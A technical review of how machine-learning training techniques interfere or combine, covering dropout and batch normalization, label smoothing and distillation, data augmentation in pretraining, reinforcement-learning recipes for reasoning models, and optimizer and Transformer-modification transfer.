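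Wang and colleagues also found two changes that raised accuracy separately but lowered it when combined. LayerScale, which multiplies each layer's output by learned factors, raised accuracy from 83.86% to 84.16%. SwiGLU, a component common in language models, raised it to 83.94% on its own. With both, accuracy was 83.70%, lower than with neither. They kept LayerScale and left out SwiGLU.

The updated design helped more on segmentation than on ImageNet. The large model scored 52.0 on segmentation, compared with 49.3 for DeiT-III, a gain equal to 5.3% of the gap between DeiT-III and a perfect score. On ImageNet, the score rose from 84.5% to 84.9%, or 2.6% of the gap.

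## How improvements interfere with one another

LayerScale and SwiGLU work badly together, but the accuracy scores in *ViT-5* don't show why. Researchers have found causes for a few other conflicts and, in most cases, ways to reduce the damage.

### Too little work for each GPU

*Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun et al., 2016) proposed skipping random layers, partly because very deep networks took so long to train. Splitting each batch across several GPUs, which combine their gradients before the next update, also saves time.

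Stanford DAWN combined stochastic depth with training on four GPUs for a 110-layer ResNet. Stochastic depth should have given a 1.25x speedup and the four GPUs a 4x speedup, or 5x together, but the measured speedup was 1.62x.

The 4x figure holds only if every GPU has enough work to stay busy. The team kept the batch size constant, so each GPU received a quarter of the images. A GPU processes many images in parallel, so a quarter of the images can take much more than a quarter of the time. The GPUs also have to exchange gradients at every step, however few images they process.

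Exchanging gradients between GPUs can shrink the speedup from stochastic depth. As an invented example, suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds on one GPU. Four GPUs cut the computation to 25 milliseconds but need another 25 to exchange gradients, so the speedup is 2x. Stochastic depth then cuts the computation from 25 milliseconds to 20, but the exchange still takes 25. The whole step goes from 50 milliseconds to 45, a speedup of 1.11x instead of the 1.25x it would be without the exchange.

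A larger batch would give each GPU more work per exchange, but when Stanford DAWN tried this, the network never reached the target accuracy. Larger batches mean fewer updates per pass through the data. Each update uses a more precise gradient, but that doesn't make up for the missing updates. In *DAWNBench*, Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues measured this trade-off on a 56-layer ResNet, adjusting the learning rate to each batch size. Batches of 32 images needed the fewest passes, and batches of 2,048 gave the most images per second. A compromise of 256 reached 93.38% accuracy, 0.43 points below the best result with 32, and was 1.9 times as fast.

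Later teams did get large batches to work. According to Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018), the top entry on CIFAR-10 needed large batches with warmup, low-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles. But training with large batches could still take more epochs. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* compares entries that trained the same translation model on one server and on 24. The larger system processed data 10.9 times faster, but its batches were about 50 times larger and it needed six epochs instead of two, so training was only 3.6 times faster.

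Stochastic depth and multiple GPUs may be independent even though combining them gave a 1.62x speedup instead of the predicted 5x. The prediction multiplies a published 1.25x speedup from stochastic depth by an assumed 4x from perfect scaling across four GPUs, instead of using two measurements from the same system. If stochastic depth gave its full 1.25x, the four GPUs gave only 1.30x, which would explain the gap without any interference.

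### Dropout breaks an assumption of batch normalization

Batch normalization keeps the values inside a network on a standard scale. During training, it subtracts each unit's mean over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. At test time, it uses running averages of the mean and variance from training, which work only if the mean and variance haven't changed.

Dropout violates this assumption. In training, it keeps each value with probability p, multiplies the kept values by 1/p and sets the others to zero. At test time, it does nothing. The multiplication preserves the mean but not the variance. For values with mean c and variance v, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, derive

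variance in training = (c² + v)/p − c²

variance at test time = v

If the values have a mean of zero and dropout keeps half of them, their variance is twice as large in training as at test time. Batch normalization then divides the test values by a standard deviation that is too large by a factor of 1.41. The resulting scaling error can grow as it passes through later layers.

Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, by adding dropout directly before the last batch normalization in each block of layers. The table shows error rates averaged over five runs.

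| Network | Parameters | No dropout | 50% dropout | 50% dropout, corrected averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.8 million | 22.58% | 31.45% | 26.98% |
| PreResNet | 1.8 million | 23.73% | 32.45% | 26.57% |
| ResNeXt | 34.5 million | 17.78% | 19.04% | 18.24% |
| Wide ResNet | 36.5 million | 19.17% | 21.08% | 20.70% |

For the last column, they passed the training images through the finished network again with dropout off and recorded new means and variances. This changed none of the trained parameters, so the improvement must come from the corrected means and variances. The correction undid half the damage in DenseNet and two thirds in PreResNet, but only a fifth in Wide ResNet. In *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) had already identified the mismatch and used the same correction to set records on CIFAR-10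 and CIFAR-100 without data augmentation.

Some of the remaining damage may come from too much regularization. Li and colleagues also applied dropout just once, after all the batch normalization layers, where it can't cause a mismatch. A 50% rate still raised DenseNet's error to 23.49%, but a 10% rate lowered it to 21.86%. On ImageNet, 20% dropout in this position lowered the error of three large networks by about 0.2 points each.

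Dropout can also work inside the blocks. Li and colleagues argue that wide layers reduce the mismatch when a layer of weights separates dropout from the next batch normalization. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *How to Use Dropout Correctly on Residual Networks with Batch Normalization*, found that extra width does little if the weights average zero. They recommend placing dropout after the last batch normalization in a block but before its last layer of weights. The block's output is then added to the values from a shortcut around the block, which dilutes the mismatch. Some dropout rates can still do harm in this position. Li and colleagues had tried 50% dropout before the last layer of weights in each PreResNet block, and the error rose from 23.73% to 25.50%.

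### Label smoothing removes information that distillation uses

In distillation, a student network learns from the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to wrong answers as well as to the right one. A teacher might assign a photograph of a toy poodle some chance of being a miniature poodle and almost no chance of being a tench, a kind of fish. These probabilities show the student which categories look alike. Label smoothing trains the teacher to assign all wrong answers the same probability, so a teacher trained this way can classify images better but pass less information to the student.

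*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports a case on MNIST in which a more accurate teacher produced a less accurate student. A teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had an error rate of 0.59%, but its student had 0.91%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing, because the second teacher was also trained without dropout.

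The CIFAR-10 experiment by Müller and colleagues avoids this problem. Label smoothing again improved the teacher, but students of the smoothed teacher did no better than networks trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes did worse. Students of teachers trained without label smoothing beat those networks at every setting tested. Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information a teacher's outputs contain about which of 600 training images, drawn from two categories, was the input. With label smoothing, the estimate fell to little more than one bit, which is enough to identify the category but almost nothing else about the image.

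Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed that smoothing harms students. They found that students of smoothed teachers did about as well as other students or better. They accepted that smoothing erases information, but argued that it also moves similar categories, such as two kinds of poodle, further apart, which helps the student where mistakes are most likely.

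Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, explained much of the disagreement by the temperature T, a setting that controls how evenly the teacher's probabilities are spread:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

Here z_k is the network's raw score for category k. A higher temperature makes the wrong answers more prominent. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student on photographs of 200 bird species, averaged over three runs.

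| Teacher | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 80.17% | 80.81% |
| With label smoothing | 80.95% | 80.43% |

Label smoothing and the higher temperature each helped alone, but together they did worse than either one, with an interaction of −1.16 points. Chandrasegaran and colleagues explain that a teacher trained with label smoothing still gives categories similar to the correct one slightly higher probabilities than other wrong answers. Raising the temperature amplifies these differences, which pulls similar categories back together in the student and undoes the benefit that Shen and colleagues described.

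On ImageNet, training the teacher with label smoothing barely changed a ResNet-18 student's accuracy at a distillation temperature of T = 1 (71.6% with smoothing, 71.5% without). At T = 3, smoothing lowered it from 69.6% to 66.6%. Chandrasegaran and colleagues therefore recommend T = 1 for smoothed teachers. The effect also depends on the student, since a ResNet-50 student still did slightly better with the smoothed teacher at T = 3 (75.8% against 75.4%).

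Repeating the failed distillation runs from *Bag of Tricks* with the temperature set to T = 1 would be a simple test of whether the smoothed teacher caused the failures.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation helps language models most on tokens that are hard to predict. It didn't measure where smoothing the student's own labels helps, but calculated from a formula that it should help most on easy tokens. This suggests that the two methods don't duplicate each other.

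### Noisy text makes distant words harder to predict

Good new text is becoming scarce, so developers of language models may have to train on the same text many times. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a model of 150 million parameters and only 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of the usual amount for that size. The baseline's loss on held-out text fell to 4.015 after 16 epochs, then rose as the model memorized its training text.

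Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the training examples:

- **Token noise** replaces some input tokens with a mask symbol or with random tokens. The model still has to predict the original text.
- **Reversal** presents half the sequences backwards, with a marker that gives the direction.
- **Offset prediction** trains the model to predict a token further ahead than the next one, with a marker that gives the distance. One version uses distances of one or two tokens equally often. Another goes up to five but favors short distances.

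They turned all of these off when measuring the loss, so the model only had to predict the next token of ordinary text. Used alone, the two-token version of offset prediction lowered the loss to 3.890 and the five-token version lowered it to 3.870. Reversal gave a loss of 3.910. Random replacement gave 3.912 when it affected 5% of tokens and 3.841 when it affected 15%, the lowest loss of any single method.

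| Combination | Lowest loss | Best single part tested |
|---|---|---|
| Offset up to 2, 5% masking | 3.937 | 3.890 |
| Offset up to 2, 15% masking | 4.004 | 3.890 |
| Offset up to 5, 15% random tokens | 3.995 | 3.841 |
| Offset up to 5, reversal | 3.841 | 3.870 |
| Offset up to 5, reversal, 15% random tokens | 3.879 | 3.841 |
| Offset up to 5, reversal, 5% random tokens | 3.805 | 3.870 |

Token noise removed much of the benefit of offset prediction. The two-token version lowered the loss by 0.125 alone, by 0.078 with 5% masking and by only 0.011 with 15% masking. Chen and colleagues didn't test 5% masking alone, but whatever its effect, the two methods interfere, because together they lower the loss less than offset prediction does alone. These differences are far larger than the 0.008 variation between runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which used a model of similar size.

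The proposed explanation is that predicting a distant token depends on the words just before it, and noise corrupts those words, making the task so hard that the model learns little from it. Reversal changes the order of the words but keeps all of them, so offset prediction can still work.

Separately, reversal and offset prediction reduced loss by 0.105 and 0.145, which sum to 0.250, but together they reduced it by only 0.174. The gains therefore overlap in the terms used here, although Chen and colleagues call the pair synergistic and it does beat each part alone. Loss becomes harder to reduce as it approaches a floor, but that can't explain the whole shortfall. On the loss curve from the first section, the two gains would be independent only if the floor were about 3.81, and the best combination reached a lower loss than that.

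The best rate of random replacement also depended on which other methods were used. Alone, it worked best at 15%, but adding that much to reversal and offset prediction raised the loss from 3.841 to 3.879. Adding 5% lowered it to 3.805. Choosing the best setting for each method separately and then combining all three would have given a worse result than random replacement alone.

### Which conflicts can retuning remove?

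Retuning can resolve a conflict caused by a badly chosen setting. Lowering the temperature made the smoothed teacher the better choice for the bird photographs, and lowering weight decay made dropout useful in ResNet-50.

The learning rate can also affect how much two improvements interfere. Chen and colleagues ran most of their comparisons at a constant learning rate, then lowered it at the end of training for eight of their recipes. The loss of the five-token version with 15% random tokens fell from 3.995 to 3.909, while no other recipe improved by more than 0.017. The combination still did worse than random replacement alone, which reached 3.826, but the gap shrank by almost half.

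If a change has an adjustable strength, turning it down to zero always avoids interference, but only by removing the change. The change helps the full recipe only if its best strength there is above zero. This was true of random replacement, since 5% noise did better than none.

Changing the learning rate doesn't fix every conflict. Dropout before batch normalization causes a variance mismatch at any learning rate, and fixing it requires moving the dropout or correcting batch normalization's running averages. A better learning rate also can't shorten the exchange of gradients between GPUs. *Analysis of DAWNBench* describes one translation entry on 32 servers in which communication took up 71% of the run time. A method that reduces only computation could speed up that run by at most 1.41x.

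Retuning also can't restore the information that label smoothing erases from a teacher, but losing it may lower the student's accuracy only slightly. When Chandrasegaran and colleagues used MobileNet-V2 as the student on the bird photographs, its best accuracy was 81.9% with the ordinary teacher, at T = 2, and 81.7% with the smoothed teacher, at T = 1.

### Can builders predict a conflict?

The conflict between dropout and batch normalization was the easiest of these to predict, because it follows from the variance formula without any training. The formula is less useful for predicting how much the error will rise. When dropout comes directly before batch normalization, the formula doesn't depend on the network's width or depth, yet the same 50% dropout rate raised the error by 1.3 points in ResNeXt and by 8.9 points in DenseNet.

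Knowing the mechanism isn't always enough to predict whether a combination will help or hurt. Müller and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both saw that label smoothing packs the images of each category into a tighter cluster. Müller's team expected this to hurt student models in distillation, while Shen's team expected it to help. Only experiments at several temperatures showed when each was right.

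Chen and colleagues propose a general rule that their augmentations work together when they preserve each other's signal and interfere when they corrupt it. The rule fits most of their results, but they formed it after seeing those results. It also gives no threshold for how much corruption is too much, though 5% random replacement helped. A stronger test would be to predict the results of new pairs in advance, such as 5% random replacement with offset prediction but without reversal.

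Builders can find likely conflicts by checking what each method depends on in the rest of the recipe, such as a stable variance or uncorrupted text, and whether another change removes it. They can then test the suspect pairs first. Tests that stop short of a complete run may mislead them, though. Chen and colleagues found that comparisons at a constant learning rate mostly gave the same ranking as complete runs. The one notable exception was offset prediction with 15% random tokens, the pair with the strongest conflict.

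## Adding and removing techniques in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to make a language model better at mathematics and programming. Researchers have proposed many changes to this stage since 2024 but disagree about how many are worth combining. One team added five techniques to a plain recipe and gained 20 points on a mathematics test, while another added two standard techniques to a plain recipe and lost 10 points on the same test.

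### Learning from checkable answers

The model reads a problem, writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer. A program compares the final answer with the known one and assigns a reward, such as 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens in well-rewarded responses more likely and the tokens in the others less likely.

Solving an easy problem should count for less than solving a hard one, so the algorithm needs an estimate of the reward to expect. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict it, which *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as potentially expensive for language models. GRPO, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares them with one another:

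advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six are right, each right answer gets only 0.58.

GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far one batch of answers can change the model. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the answer. Once this ratio rises above 1.2 in a good answer, or falls below 0.8 in a bad one, the token stops affecting the update.

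### DAPO's five steps

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition questions, from the same starting model. Yu and Zhang's team reached only 30% with plain GRPO, then added techniques one after another.

| Step | Problem and remedy | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% | |
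| Overlong filtering | Answers cut off at the length limit count as wrong even if the reasoning was sound, so training ignores them | 36% | +6 |
| Clip-higher | The model's answers become nearly identical, so the upper clipping limit rises from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38% | +2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Answers grow too long, so a penalty builds up over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit | 41% | +3 |
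| Token-level loss | A token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer, so all tokens get equal weight | 42% | +1 |
| Dynamic sampling | Problems that the model always or never solves teach it nothing, so others replace them | 50% | +8 |

Clip-higher works because the usual clipping limit restricts rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise almost to 100%. The reason for dynamic sampling follows from the GRPO formula, in which every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group earn the same reward.

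The full recipe beat DeepSeek's result with half as many training steps, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still builds on it. How much each technique contributed is less certain, because the measured gains depend on the order in which the techniques were added. Dynamic sampling was added last, when the model could already solve many problems every time, so its gain may have been larger than it would have been in the plain recipe.

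The smallest gain could also be noise. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each question, which reduces the randomness from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), three GRPO runs that differed only in their seeds scored 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7% on AIME questions with a 7-billion-parameter model. Yu and colleagues kept token-level loss partly because it made training more stable.

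### Two techniques instead of five

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these techniques separately under one setup. The tests used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version that had only been pretrained and an aligned version with further training.

Clip-higher helped the aligned models but had little effect on the base models, and sometimes made them worse. Token-level loss helped the base models, while the aligned models usually did better with GRPO's original weighting. Overlong filtering was clearly useful when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens, but much less useful when the limit was 20,000.

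Liu and colleagues then combined the two techniques that worked best on base models into a recipe called Lite PPO. One is token-level loss, and the other subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. When nearly all answers to a problem earn the same reward, dividing by the group's own tiny standard deviation can make the updates too large.

Lite PPO beat both GRPO and the full DAPO recipe on six mathematics tests. On the smaller model, performance with the other two recipes peaked and then collapsed. But Liu and colleagues chose Lite PPO's two techniques using the same base models they used in this comparison, while the DAPO team developed its recipe on a model at least four times larger and with longer answers. The result therefore shows that a small set of techniques chosen for one model can beat a larger set chosen for another, but not that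 five techniques are too many.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of Lite PPO's advantage to leaving out overlong filtering. This seems to conflict with their separate test, in which filtering helped at 8,000 tokens, the usual limit in their experiments.

### A simple recipe that got worse

He, Qu and colleagues (2025, *JustRL*) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already learned to reason by imitating larger models. They used GRPO with clip-higher and fixed settings, without a length penalty or dynamic sampling.

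| Starting model | Before | JustRL | More complex rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 37.65% | 54.87% | 53.08% (ProRL-V2) |
| OpenMath-Nemotron | 56.74% | 64.32% | 63.81% (QuestA) |

The scores are averages over nine mathematics tests. ProRL-V2 trains in nine stages with changing settings, and QuestA gives the model partial solutions as hints. JustRL used about half as many tokens as either, assuming the other two discarded half of their samples. The recipes also used different training problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the extra techniques. JustRL still includes some earlier improvements, since it took clip-higher, its training problems and its answer checker from DAPO.

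JustRL then tried adding techniques to the first model. A DAPO-style length penalty cut the AIME 2024 score from 55% to 50%. The score fell to 45% with both the penalty and a more lenient answer checker, which accepts right answers that the simple one rejects. JustRL did not test the lenient checker without the penalty, so it might be harmless alone.

He and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model settle on short answers before it had explored enough alternatives. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 1.3 to between 0.5 and 0.6. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because entropy can be a poor guide to performance. In a larger study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), two runs had almost identical entropy at every step, but the one with larger batches did much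 better.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. Instead of comparing single scores, they fitted a curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that the model solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the training compute and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises.

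A change that halves C_mid has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at every budget, but its effect on the score depends on the length of training. The full recipe has a fitted C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours and a fitted B of 1.92. With these values, halving C_mid would take the model from 50% to 79% of its possible gain at 2,542 GPU-hours, but only from 97% to 99% at 16,000. The speedups from several such changes could therefore multiply perfectly and still add almost nothing to the final score of a long run.

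Extra compute can't raise a recipe's ceiling. A recipe with a ceiling of 0.52 will never reach 0.55, so a change that raises the ceiling to 0.61 has an infinite compute-equivalent gain at 0.55. Multiplying gains therefore makes no sense here, and the useful question is whether a second change would raise the ceiling further.

Short tests can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong change. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 slowed early progress, with C_mid rising to 10,909 GPU-hours, but it raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens had almost the same effect. The published curves don't include a run with both changes, so it is unclear whether the two improvements add up.

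### ScaleRL's overlapping gains

Khatri and colleagues first tested changes on a recipe similar to GRPO with clip-higher, using about 4,000 GPU-hours per run. They then combined the best options, all already published, into ScaleRL. In their comparison, ScaleRL had a higher performance ceiling than four established recipes, including GRPO and DAPO.

Two changes had especially large effects in the early tests. The first was calculating the model's final layer in a more precise number format, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, which distorts the clipping ratio, and the extra precision reduces this mismatch. The second change was a loss called CISPO, which caps the ratio but lets every token contribute to the update. It also raised the ceiling substantially compared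 with DAPO's loss.

In the leave-one-out test, each version of ScaleRL had one choice reverted and was trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings were all within 0.02 of one another, about the margin of error estimated from three repeated runs. The versions differed mostly in speed. For example, CISPO had a steepness B of 2.01, compared with 1.77 for DAPO's loss.

The precision fix added 0.09 to the early recipe's ceiling but almost nothing to the full recipe's, which suggests that its benefit overlaps strongly with that of other techniques in the full recipe. This is probably because CISPO is less sensitive to errors in the ratio, so either change fixes much of the same problem. The early ceiling is extrapolated from a shorter run, though, so the 0.09 is less certain than the leave-one-out results.

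The changes may still complement each other in keeping training stable, which matters because a high fitted ceiling is of little use if training fails before the model gets near it. The early recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The precision fix extended this to about 6,000 and CISPO to about 7,000, while ScaleRL with larger batches trained steadily for 100,000.

Removing the precision fix also hurt performance more in a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Someone who dropped the fix because it seemed redundant at 8 billion parameters would have lost performance after scaling up.

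### Why the results disagree

The four studies tested some of the same techniques, but with very different results.

| Technique | Yu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | He and colleagues | Khatri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | +2 points | Helped aligned models, not base models | In the starting recipe | In the starting recipe |
| Length penalty | +3 points | Not tested | −5 points | No better than interrupting long answers |
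| Token-level loss | +1 point | Helped base models, usually not aligned ones | Not tested | Best of three options in early tests |
| Dropping problems that teach nothing | +8 points | Not tested | Left out | Raised the ceiling in early tests |

The choice between base and aligned models can't explain the conflict over clip-higher, because Yu and colleagues also started from a base model. The number of updates per batch of answers may matter more. Yu's group made 16, while the batch sizes in Liu and colleagues' setup suggest only one. With more updates, token probabilities have more chances to reach the clipping limit. Liu and colleagues found that clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in their base models, so raising the limit could hardly help.

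The effect of clipping also depends on the architecture. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that stronger token-level clipping, which is usually used to stabilize training, made the mismatch between generation and training grow faster in mixture-of-experts models.

Training budgets explain some of the other differences. The harm from JustRL's length penalty became visible only after about 2,000 steps. The published configuration for *Tricks or Traps?* stops at 500 steps, so a test of that length would have missed it.

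The papers also compared length penalties with different alternatives. The JustRL team compared a penalty with no penalty, while Khatri and colleagues compared one with a phrase instructing the model to stop thinking and answer. Khatri and colleagues' penalty applied only to correct answers, whereas DAPO's applied to wrong ones too. Given these differences, the three results could all be right.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) shows how a stronger baseline can remove a gain. It tested CARE, a method that can stop each round of training early, with GRPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. CARE seemed to help REINFORCE but added no measurable gain to GRPO at 7 billion parameters, possibly because CARE and GRPO reduce the same instability.

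Whether a technique appears to help can also depend on the measure. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, a modified GRPO that makes answers more varied beat the original in only one of three seeds when the model had one attempt per question. With 256 attempts, only one of which had to be right, it beat the original in all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

Comparisons of algorithms under a single setup haven't produced a universal ranking. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE for training models to search for information, with all other settings fixed. GRPO training often collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE remained stable. GRPO still beat PPO on questions that required several linked facts, but PPO did better on simpler ones.

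*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight algorithms in about 240 runs on Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Changing the loss function moved scores by about 1 point, the general type of training by about 10, and the model's size by about 50. The algorithms' rankings changed with model size, task and how strictly the grader matched answers. The 1-point figure is weak evidence about GRPO's variants because the loss functions it covers were mainly versions of DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The study also had no results for its GRPO-style method at 3 or 7 billion parameters.

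## Combined gains in language-model pretraining

Pretraining accounted for over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek's V3 model, according to Wen and colleagues, so even a modest improvement to it can save a lot of money. Researchers have published many proposed improvements, but a change is worth combining with others only if it works outside the code and settings in which its inventors tested it. Most published changes to language-model architecture have not worked elsewhere.

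### Most changes do not carry over

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) used one codebase to reimplement dozens of published changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. They compared each version with a 223-million-parameter baseline under the same settings, matching either the number of parameters or operations where they could.

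Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, four of them by 0.01 or less. Fewer than 15 of these gains could be combined, because five come from versions of one idea, a gated layer that multiplies two transformed copies of its input, and each layer can use only one version. The best of the five, SwiGLU, lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. RMSNorm, a simpler way of keeping values inside the network on a standard scale, lowered it to 1.821 and also made training faster. The largest reductions, to 1.785 and 1.758, came from two mixture-of-experts designs with many more parameters.

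Most of the successful changes were small adjustments, made the model larger or slower, or were developed by their inventors in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. The last group suggests that gains depend on implementation details. To rule out their own mistakes, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the reimplementations. The six who replied all confirmed that the reimplementations were correct.

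Poor settings could also explain the failures. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without special tuning, and that the shared settings should have happened to suit a few of the variants anyway. They tested the tuning explanation on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The best of 25 attempts to improve it lowered its loss at an early point in training from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. Only two of the 25 beat the starting settings, so improving it was hard. But the improvement of 0.135 is more than twice the largest advantage that any variant had over the baseline at that point. Although part of it came from a slightly larger model with fewer repetitions rather than from tuning, fixed settings could easily have hidden gains the size of SwiGLU's.

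This test mostly added one improvement at a time and included very few combinations. One of those combinations involved ReZero, which makes each layer contribute nothing at the start of training. The table shows the final loss.

| | Layer normalization | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Usual start | 1.838 | 1.821 |
| ReZero | 1.858 | 1.875 |

RMSNorm lowered the loss by 0.017 in the baseline and raised it by the same amount with ReZero. Each of the four losses comes from a single run, and the ReZero models used a different optimizer, so the reversal could be due to chance or to the optimizer.

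SwiGLU and RMSNorm have since become standard. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) included both in their baseline when they repeated the exercise with newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with 19 modified recipes and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. The baseline's average had a standard deviation of 0.21 points across three seeds. Six recipes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, seven were within two standard deviations of it, and six were worse by more than two.

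Among 19 comparisons, some will look good by chance. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained. Training with one of them, HybridNorm, then broke down at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds.

Some of the changes may have failed mainly because of how Zhao and colleagues tested them. Attention Residuals gave a consistent improvement in the original work by Chen and colleagues, but here it lowered the average score by 6 points and raised the loss by 13%. A gap that large suggests a problem with the settings or with this version of the method. Zhao and colleagues also left out part of another method, HyperConnections, because their code had no place for it.

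They included a few pairs. QK-Norm rescales the values that determine how strongly the model attends to each earlier word, and selective attention lets the model learn to ignore distracting words.

| Recipe | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| QK-Norm | 48.8% | 51.3% |
| Selective attention | 48.7% | 51.0% |
| Both | 48.5% | 51.1% |

At the larger size, the separate gains sum to 2.5 points, but the pair gained only 1.2. This 1.3-point shortfall is probably real, because an interaction measured from four single runs would have a typical error of about 0.4 points if the noise is the same as at 1.2 billion parameters. But the measured shortfall is probably larger than the true one. All seven promising recipes that Zhao and colleagues trained at this size beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, about twice their average lead at the smaller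 size, and all seven were compared with the same single baseline run. If that run did worse than usual by chance, every gain is overstated, and so is the overlap between them.

### Optimizer speedups and the settings they depend on

An optimizer is easier to transfer than a new layer because it works with almost any architecture. But many published speedups came from comparisons with weak baselines, as the first section described. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers with the same procedure. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data, then used the results to predict good settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

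At that size, Muon's speedup over AdamW had fallen to about 1.1x, and Muon no longer improved benchmark scores, which averaged 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. NAdamW, which adds a look-ahead known as Nesterov momentum to AdamW, was also about 1.1x faster than AdamW. Muon also includes Nesterov momentum, so its other feature, updating whole matrices, seemed to contribute little at this size. A curve fitted to the results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

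Later work suggests that the decline came from how the settings changed with model size. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon kept a speedup of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They set each layer's learning rate by a rule that keeps the effect of an update constant as layers get wider, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. When they scaled Muon's settings in a way that works well for AdamW, the speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1x.

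This could explain the earlier result. Wen and colleagues had concluded from smaller models that Muon's learning rate was the only setting that needed to change with size, so they kept its weight decay the same. They checked their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. The two studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so the explanation isn't certain. Qiu and colleagues checked their larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and none of these changes improved the results for any optimizer.

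In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) removed the dependence on weight decay in another way. Multiplying a weight matrix in a modern Transformer by a constant often leaves the output almost unchanged, so the matrix's direction is what matters. Weight decay mainly affects how fast that direction changes, because an update of a given size turns a small matrix further than a large one. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size of each matrix and of each update, so the learning rate directly controls how fast the direction changes. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with weight decay was about 10% faster than AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training.

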